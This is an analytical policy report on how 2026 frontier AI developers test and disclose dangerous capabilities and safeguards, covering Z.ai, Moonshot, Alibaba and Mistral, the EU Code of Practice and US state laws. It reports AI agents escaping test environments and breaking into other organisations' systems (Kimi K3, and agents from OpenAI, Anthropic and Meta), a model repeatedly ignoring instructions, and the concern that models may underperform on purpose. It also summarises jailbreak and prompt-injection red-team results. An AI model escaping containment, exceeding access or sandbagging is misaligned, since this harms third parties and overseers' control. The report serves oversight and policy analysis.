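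Z.ai worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the work as intensive red-teaming and reports that it uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. But the partners were using the model to attack other people's software. The results help the software's owners fix the flaws and are good evidence of the model's ability, but they don't show whether the model would give a criminal the same help.

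There is a good case for letting defenders use such a model, because refusals that stop attackers can also stop people responding to attacks. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by making organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent restriction with Z.ai's temporary one.

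Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is included when someone downloads the weights. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August and acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with them.

A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers were writing for Anthropic, which had an interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Claude also runs on servers where Anthropic can add filters.

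CAISI had no such commercial interest, and it had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. According to its 8 July report, the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits and stated no bad intentions, the model never refused. Z.ai therefore had more than five weeks to respond to a published warning before it announced GLM-5.3, and two more before it released the weights. The two weeks of extra safety work either didn't address the problem or didn't solve it.

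Z.ai's claims about the model's ability have held up much better. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench, another test of exploit building, where the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

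### What Z.ai left unpublished about GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also found strengths that Z.ai hadn't reported. CAISI ran the model as an office agent with access to emails, calendars and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked the model. It then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. These results suggest that Z.ai's product safety staff do effective work.

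GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI measured how readily the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, defenders may have less than six months to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar skill.

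### Alibaba's two safety teams

Alibaba divides its safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the group's security team. The Future of Life Institute lists this "two-layered safety strategy" among the company's strengths. Presumably the Qwen team trains the models to respond safely and the security team protects the services that run them. Alibaba also makes safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts and answers. Like the risk controls DeepSeek recommends, they help only if a service's operator uses them.

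Dangerous-capability tests could easily end up as neither team's job. A security team is used to dealing with fraud and attacks on a company's own systems, while a model team mostly wants to know whether the next version is better. Alibaba has published no safety framework that would settle which team should check whether Qwen could help someone make a biological weapon, or who would act on the result.

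The Institute found that Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, give a more detailed picture of one model. A team led by Fudan University in Shanghai tested Qwen3-VL, which works with both text and images, on standard safety questions, established jailbreaks, prompts in 18 languages, and compliance with American, European and other rules. Higher scores are safer:

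| Text-only test | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety questions | 80.19% | 91.59% | 88.06% | 66.60% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.42% | 54.26% | 41.17% | 46.39% |
| 18 languages | 64.00% | 77.50% | 67.00% | 45.97% |
| Compliance with rules | 77.11% | 90.22% | 73.54% | 45.97% |

Qwen3-VL ranked second to GPT-5.2 at following written rules, but it resisted jailbreaks less well than Grok 4.1 Fast, which did much worse on everything else. Ma and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL is reliable where a rule clearly applies but brittle when someone disguises a request. A developer could produce this pattern by training a model mainly to pass official content tests like those Chinese law requires, though the study doesn't establish that Alibaba did so. Qwen3-VL was much harder to mislead in tests that combined text and images, scoring 78.89% under attack.

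None of this measures Qwen's dangerous capabilities. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 gives some hacking results for the newer Qwen3.8-Max. But Z.ai had little reason to bring out a competitor's full ability, so the 26 ExploitGym tasks that Qwen solved are best read as a minimum.

### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The model is close to the leading American models at programming. In Z.ai's comparison, it scored 88.3% on a test of command-line work and 67.5% on a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 88.8% and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

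UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together during the eleven days between those dates and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two tests. In one of these, ExploitBench, a model receives one of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

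The second test was the simulated company network that UK AISI had used for GPT-5.5. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself once someone had given it access to the network. They also warned that the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't include a penalty for setting off alarms.

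In April, GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in one of ten attempts at that network. One success in ten is too few to show that the models are equally capable, but OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cyber and added safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the evaluation. Moonshot AI had the two institutes' findings, including the warning about safeguards, before the planned release date. It still went on to publish the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed. In August, the American security firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

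For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI instead removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, but kept general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It introduced the model on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

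This is a better idea for an open-weight model than refusal training, because a user can't unlock knowledge the model never acquired. Someone could still teach it hacking with further training, but that takes more data and skill than removing refusals. The harder problem is that hacking and programming overlap. If Z.ai is right that GLM-5.3's hacking improved as a side effect of general programming practice, removing the explicitly cyber-related material may leave much of the ability in place. Moonshot AI would need to compare the model with a version trained on the full data, or at least with K3, to find out how much of the ability it had removed.

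The promise is also weaker than a fixed threshold because it lets Moonshot AI publish a more dangerous model each time a competitor advances the frontier, even if the competitor restricts its own model with filters and registration. But Moonshot AI can't keep the promise unless someone measures K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, which gives the company a reason to run dangerous-capability tests or pay for them.

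### Could national testers replace company teams?

Few people can run realistic network attacks or judge a virology protocol, and it would be wasteful for every Chinese developer to hire its own. A national laboratory could test all their models in the same way, making the results easier to compare. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has already tried something like this. In its 2025 assessment of severe risks, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Those results predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so they don't show how risky either model is.

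The test of K3 is the best evidence that outside testers can be fast enough. UK AISI and CAISI published their results within a week of its launch and before the planned release of the weights. However, politics can delay publication. A former State Department official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. Chinese developers may also be reluctant to give unreleased weights to an American or British agency, so a Chinese laboratory is the more realistic choice for tests that need a helpful-only model.

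The K3 assessment was also narrow. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, testers could run only some cyber tests, so the estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. The assessment did not cover biology. Outside testers also usually see a model only when it is nearly finished. GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew during the later stages of training, and only people inside Z.ai could have tested it every few days and changed the training when the scores jumped.

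National testers could therefore take over the work that needs rare experts, while developers remained responsible for routine testing during training and for fixing safeguards. Z.ai's ten or so safety staff may be enough for those tasks if the company gives them the time and authority. CAISI could tell Z.ai in July that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit, but it could not make the company fix the problem before the next release.

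## Mistral and the European Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, unlike CAISI, has been able to make a company reduce the risks of a powerful model or withdraw the model from the European market. Mistral, which is based in Paris, signed the EU's voluntary code on how to test such models, but it has told the public much less about its testing than Meta, which refused to sign.

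### Large 3, a model card without safety tests

Mistral released the open-weight model Large 3 on 2 December 2025. Its model card explains how to run the model, recommends settings and compares its performance with that of similar models. The known limitations it lists are weaker reasoning than specialised models, weaker handling of images, and the difficulty of running such a large model. The card reports no safety tests, and the Future of Life Institute reported in its 2026 evidence sheet that it had found no mention of a dangerous-capability evaluation for Large 3. The European Open Source AI Index describes the card as mostly instructions for running the model. The Index's entry links to another company's card, apparently by mistake, but the description fits Mistral's.

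Mistral's disclosures for a model that preceded Large 3 had similar gaps. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral Medium 3 a point for publishing capability results but none for risk evaluation, naming outside testers or showing that safeguards worked. The report does quote Mistral's promise to stress-test its models throughout development for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material. If Mistral keeps that promise, it runs some safety tests without publishing the results, though these are closer to content moderation than to dangerous-capability testing.

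At the Seoul summit, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after the summit. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which ranked Mistral last of nine developers, had found none from Mistral. METR (2025) has written a sample framework that fits the European code and that Mistral could build on, with sections on qualified testers, adequate resources and outside evaluators.

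Staff numbers don't explain the gap either. Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300 (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It is unclear how many, if any, test for dangerous capabilities, but a team that large could have run the public biology and hacking tests that xAI ran with far fewer safety staff.

### Large 4 and three weeks of outside testing

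Mistral was more forthcoming about Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. It launched a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In between, Mistral had cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and unnamed state authorities red-team a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This was a good plan because the testers had a version that refused less, and Mistral could still have withheld the weights if they had found something alarming. The testers also had about twice as long as UK AISI and CAISI had with Kimi K3 before its planned release.

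But Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%, and Mistral also reports large improvements in cybersecurity. Unless the testers received newer versions, they examined a weaker model than the one anyone can now download. Mistral has quoted praise from security companies that tried the model for defensive work, but apparently hasn't published the state authorities' findings.

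Mistral's main safety result is that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three public test sets. It also advertises the model's hacking-related skills, using an index from Artificial Analysis that measures how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws. These are some of the results in Mistral's announcement:

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused | Score on the cyber index |
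|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | not given | 57% |

The refusal rates are a poor guide to how well the safeguards would withstand an attacker. Mistral measured an 87% refusal rate for GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues usually got past that model's safeguards with simple techniques. The requests used to measure refusal rates were also mostly openly harmful. Mistral promotes Large 4 as a model that doesn't refuse legitimate security work, so it may be as willing as GLM-5.2 was to build exploits when the user states no harmful purpose.

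Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, points out that none of Mistral's figures measures how the model behaves once someone has trained the refusals out of it. Maier also notes that Mistral has seen some cyber misuse in its live traffic and is adjusting its guardrails, though the adjustments won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

The capability scores deserve more attention than the refusals. Mistral reports that Large 4 solves 93% of the Cybench challenges. Meta used Muse Spark's 65.4% on the same test to argue that the model wasn't good enough at hacking to be high risk. The two companies ran the test differently, and Cybench is too easy to show that a model can carry out a complete attack. Still, Mistral can't make Meta's argument with a 93% score, and it has published no threshold for judging the result. It has apparently published nothing comparable on biological or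 chemical weapons.

### Independent tests

Outside tests of Mistral's models mostly concern older versions. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) compared two of Mistral's multimodal models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Davies (2025), writing for Euronews, reported that the Mistral models suggested ways to modify the nerve agent VX to last longer in the environment. They also helped with a script for persuading a minor to meet for sex. Enkrypt AI sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results, and answering a question about VX is different from helping someone make it. Even so, developers should want their own testing to find such answers before outsiders do.

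*Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is more favourable. It rates the model "Very Good" overall on a French-language safety test that includes questions about weapons of mass destruction. The rating applies to the model combined with a filter on its answers, not the model alone.

### Why Mistral's leaders worry more about refusals

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, argues that capable models should be released openly because closed ones may limit defenders' use or refuse to help them probe their own systems. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". In June, by contrast, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models for nearly three weeks.

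The argument is serious for cyber defence, as Hugging Face's trouble with refusals after its breach showed. But the permanent access that reassures a bank also helps criminals, whose access cannot be cut off either. OpenAI and Anthropic register users before giving them the strongest cyber models. This practice would help many defenders without giving everyone the same capabilities, though it leaves those defenders dependent on an American company. The argument is much weaker for biology, where few legitimate users need a model that will help anybody modify a pathogen.

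Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding". In Mistral's own chart of the cyber index, two Chinese open-weight models scored higher.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has been openly dismissive of the risks of artificial general intelligence. In 2024 he told The New York Times that talk of it was about "creating God" and that the influence of American AI companies on other cultures was a more immediate threat. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. Doubts about artificial general intelligence may be a reason to spend little on tests for loss of control, but they don't justify skipping tests for hacking or biological weapons, because a model that is merely useful to a criminal can be dangerous in those areas.

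### What the Code asks of a developer

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission (2025) describes the safety and security chapter as a set of practices for managing risks from the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

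A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, then assess each model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Of the seven developers considered here, only xAI and Meta have published a framework that covers most of this list.

The chapter is unusually specific about how to test. When eliciting a model's capabilities, the developer has to match the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse the model, for example by giving it tools, allowing more computing per answer or training it further. The developer must also guard against the model underperforming on purpose. For an open-weight model, this should mean testing a copy trained not to refuse. Neither Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 nor Z.ai's CyberGym score for GLM-5.3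 would be enough to meet these requirements.

The Code also requires the people who run evaluations to have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question, so a team of programmers couldn't assess biological risk alone. The developer must give them enough time, computing power, staff and access to the model. It must also bring in qualified external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable, given how few such evaluators exist, but a developer with little interest in outside testing could also use it to avoid that testing.

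### Whether Mistral's models count

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Mistral hasn't published this number for Large 4, but it has disclosed enough for an estimate. The total is roughly

C ≈ N × t × P × u

where *N* is the number of chips, *t* the training time in seconds, *P* the most operations a chip can do per second, and *u* the share of that maximum that the training achieved.

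Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen reports that the training took about two months. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At full speed, the chips would have done 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time (5.2 million seconds). Large 4 crosses the threshold if training used more than about 20% of the chips' capacity. Large training runs often use 30% to 40%, which would put Large 4 at 1.5 to 2 times the threshold.

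A second method is less conclusive. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. That is a lot of text, but other developers have reported using as much. Mistral doesn't disclose its training data. The extra weeks of training after the preview also count towards the total. Large 4 is probably over the threshold, but the published facts don't prove it.

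It is less clear whether Large 3 reached the threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,000 older chips, which would have taken nearly four months to reach the threshold at typical efficiency, but hasn't said how long the training took. Its legal documentation classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. If that classification is right, the safety chapter never applied to Large 3, and Mistral could publish a card without any safety tests and still comply with the Code. A compliance vendor's guide, *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)*, lists the older Mistral Large 2 among the models above the threshold, but that isn't an official finding. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

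Publishing the weights wouldn't exempt Large 4, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but it can contest the classification. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the provider can submit evidence that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities" or poses no systemic risk despite having them. Mistral would have some support for the first argument, since Maier notes that Large 4 came tenth of 23 models on Artificial Analysis' general index. But that argument would be hard to reconcile with Mistral's claim to customers that the model is among the world's best at cybersecurity.

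### Who signed

Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in a directory of European software companies. Earlier that month, Mensch had joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

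Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe. The complaint about overreach has some basis, since the Act doesn't specify details such as testers' qualifications. It is less persuasive as a reason to avoid the testing itself, which the Act requires anyway. Meta's report on Muse Spark already looks much like what the Code requires, with threat scenarios, a helpful-only model and outside evaluators.

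DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI weren't on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. The Act still applies to them when they offer models in Europe, which can include making weights available for download there. In practice, the Commission would have to obtain evidence from companies whose staff and records are mostly in China.

### What the AI Office sees and the public doesn't

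Under the Code, developers must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, their full safety framework, reports of serious incidents, and a report on each model with the test results, the methods and the reasons for releasing it. They must publish summaries of the framework and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. Some American state laws, by contrast, require large developers to publish their frameworks.

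Some of this secrecy is justified, because a regulator can read about a working jailbreak or a nearly successful biology test without exposing the details to people who could misuse them. But it also means the public can't tell whether Mistral sent the AI Office a thorough assessment of Large 4, including biology, or sent nothing. The AI Office may also know the thresholds that SpaceXAI applied to Grok 4.6, which the company's public framework leaves undefined. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. An entry for Large 4 would at least establish that Mistral was required to give the Commission a full assessment.

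### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission treated signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and restrict a model's sale. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be several billion dollars for Meta and €15 million for a company as small as Z.ai, well over a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

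OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that publish the most, are the first reported targets. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

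The Commission has good reason to investigate real break-ins, but other developers may conclude that they can avoid an investigation by not disclosing incidents. The same incentive discourages demanding agent tests, because a company that never runs them won't have an escaped agent to report. Disclosure may not always lead to an investigation, since Meta disclosed a similar break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 in August and the reports don't name Meta as a target. Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so hiding one is risky if somebody finds out.

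The Commission can ask Mistral how much computing went into Large 4 and which dangers it tested for, and can fine a company that gives a false or incomplete answer. It can also download Large 4, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 and test them without the developer's help, which it can't do with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. If it used these powers first on developers that have published little, publishing little would no longer be the safer choice.

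## State disclosure laws in the United States

In the United States, state governments have gone furthest in requiring AI developers to publish their safety work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect a year later. Under these laws, developers still write their own testing rules but must publish and follow them.

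### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer. The main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The United States Studies Centre in Australia estimated early on that only three models met these conditions, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI.

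California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

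A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it sets thresholds, uses external evaluators and manages the risks of using its models internally. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of third parties' involvement. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

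California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. SpaceXAI may therefore have told the state more about the risks of letting Grok 4.6 change its own software than it disclosed in its card.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That is about half the cost of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and trivial for xAI, which was worth $250 billion in February 2026. A public lawsuit would probably do more damage than the fine.

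SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These protections took effect after Devin Kim's disputed departure from xAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them. Those rules could make the law more demanding than its text, for example by specifying what a risk assessment must contain. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

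Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the reports. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits check a company against its own standards. An auditor therefore couldn't fault xAI for promising too few tests, but could establish whether xAI had run the tests it promised,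 which outsiders currently can't.

All three laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists choices the state faces, including who should be covered and how detailed frameworks should be.

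### The rules applied to real releases

xAI released Grok 4 almost six months before SB 53 took effect, so its six-week delay didn't violate the law. The same delay would probably be unlawful today, because a large developer has no grace period after deployment. Dan Hendrycks's assurance that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations wouldn't have been a defence, since the duty is to publish. xAI also had only a draft framework in July 2025, which would probably have been a second violation.

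The last column of this table is an interpretation of the statute's wording, not an official finding. It assumes each model exceeds the computing threshold.

| Model | Available to users | Full card or report | Delay | Timing under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Too late if it happened today |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | 49 days | Too late, unless the beta was mainly a test |
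| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 20 days | Probably lawful |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | Too late |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | None | Lawful |

The beta date for Grok 4.20 comes from a news article, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*. If the date is right, xAI took a week longer to publish this card than it took with Grok 4, even though the law now required publication at launch. xAI could argue that the beta didn't count as a launch, because SB 53 exempts giving a model to outsiders for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. That argument would be weak if customers used the beta for everyday work. The exemption fits Meta better, if its main reason for giving early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of users was to study the model. xAI could also have complied for either Grok model by posting a shorter notice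 on its website at launch.

Meta's 20-day delay was probably lawful because the statute requires only summaries and doesn't say how long they must be. The conclusions Meta published on launch day may have been enough, even though the evidence behind them came later.

A card that lists scores without a risk conclusion probably doesn't comply. The law requires a summary of the developer's risk assessments, and a virology score is a measurement that someone still has to assess. However, the statute doesn't define "assessment", so a developer whose framework sets a maximum score might argue that comparing the score with the limit is enough.

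In Grok 4.20's card, xAI refers to its framework and concludes that the model, with safeguards, poses no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. The card omits the release date, a much simpler requirement. The Grok 4.5 card is harder to judge. In it, SpaceXAI calls the model's biology knowledge "sub-threshold" and says its hacking ability is most useful to defenders. These brief conclusions may be enough, because the law doesn't specify how much reasoning a developer must provide. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

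The statute also limits a popular argument for releasing a model, that people can already get the same help elsewhere. It excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a downloadable Chinese model gives the same answers.

SB 53 is less clear about upgrades. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. Google, for example, decided that its February upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think didn't trigger its framework, and SB 53 largely leaves that kind of judgement to the developer.

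### Did the law change what xAI and Meta publish?

SB 53's influence is clearest in the wording and structure of xAI's documents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated two days before the law took effect, states that it complies and reproduces the legal definition of catastrophic risk. It also addresses industry standards and internal use, two subjects the law requires. xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 lists languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions in the same order as the statute.

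xAI attached a statement about its training data to the framework, as another Californian law, AB 2013, requires. It gives the amount of data only as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, reports that xAI is suing to block that law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. The episode suggests that a state can make a reluctant company publish something, but not necessarily anything informative.

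It is much less clear that SB 53 improved the substance of xAI's disclosures. xAI began publishing detailed model cards in August 2025, before California's governor signed the law on 29 September. The company added an alignment audit to the cards in April 2026 but had dropped it by July.

SB 53 may have encouraged xAI to remove its numerical limits in June, although there is no direct evidence that this was the company's reason. In 2025, xAI could exceed its own limit on lying without penalty under SB 53. Since January, a large developer that breaks its own framework has risked a fine, so precise promises are now riskier than vague ones.

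Meta's safety reporting grew from a brief card for Llama 4 to a long report on Muse Spark. SB 53 can't explain most of that improvement, because a few pages of summaries would have satisfied it. Meta's new management, its new lab and its wish to sell agents that businesses would have to trust are better explanations. Meta also published its first safety framework in February 2025, well before the law passed. The law may partly explain why Meta had its conclusions ready on launch day.

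xAI was under other pressures too. California's Attorney General opened an investigation into Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 and ordered the company to stop their creation and distribution, as California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records. That scandal is a better explanation than SB 53 for the child safety results in the Grok 4.5 card, since such images aren't catastrophic risks under the statute. But it doesn't explain why xAI listed supported languages or kept reporting biology scores. The SpaceX share offering gave the company a reason to advertise what its models could do, which may be why the July and August cards concentrate on capabilities.

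Mistral and Z.ai also became more open about safety in 2026, although SB 53 probably doesn't cover either. AI models' improved hacking skills may have led developers to say more about safety whether or not a law required it. SB 53 seems to have shaped xAI's paperwork, but there is little sign that it made xAI or Meta test more.

### Complaints and enforcement

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had caught xAI missing its deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI promised in a framework published in May to assess each new model in four areas and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

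OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework, which it did apply to these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the May document explained how its practices fit the regulations. That answer is weak on loss of control, one of the four areas in the May framework, because the older framework includes no assessment of that risk. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but the law also requires it to publish summaries of assessments made under its framework. If the Attorney General sued over the three alleged violations and won, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

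The complaint also shows why developers have an incentive to be vague. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct because OpenAI had promised something specific, while xAI's June framework contains much less that a watchdog could check.

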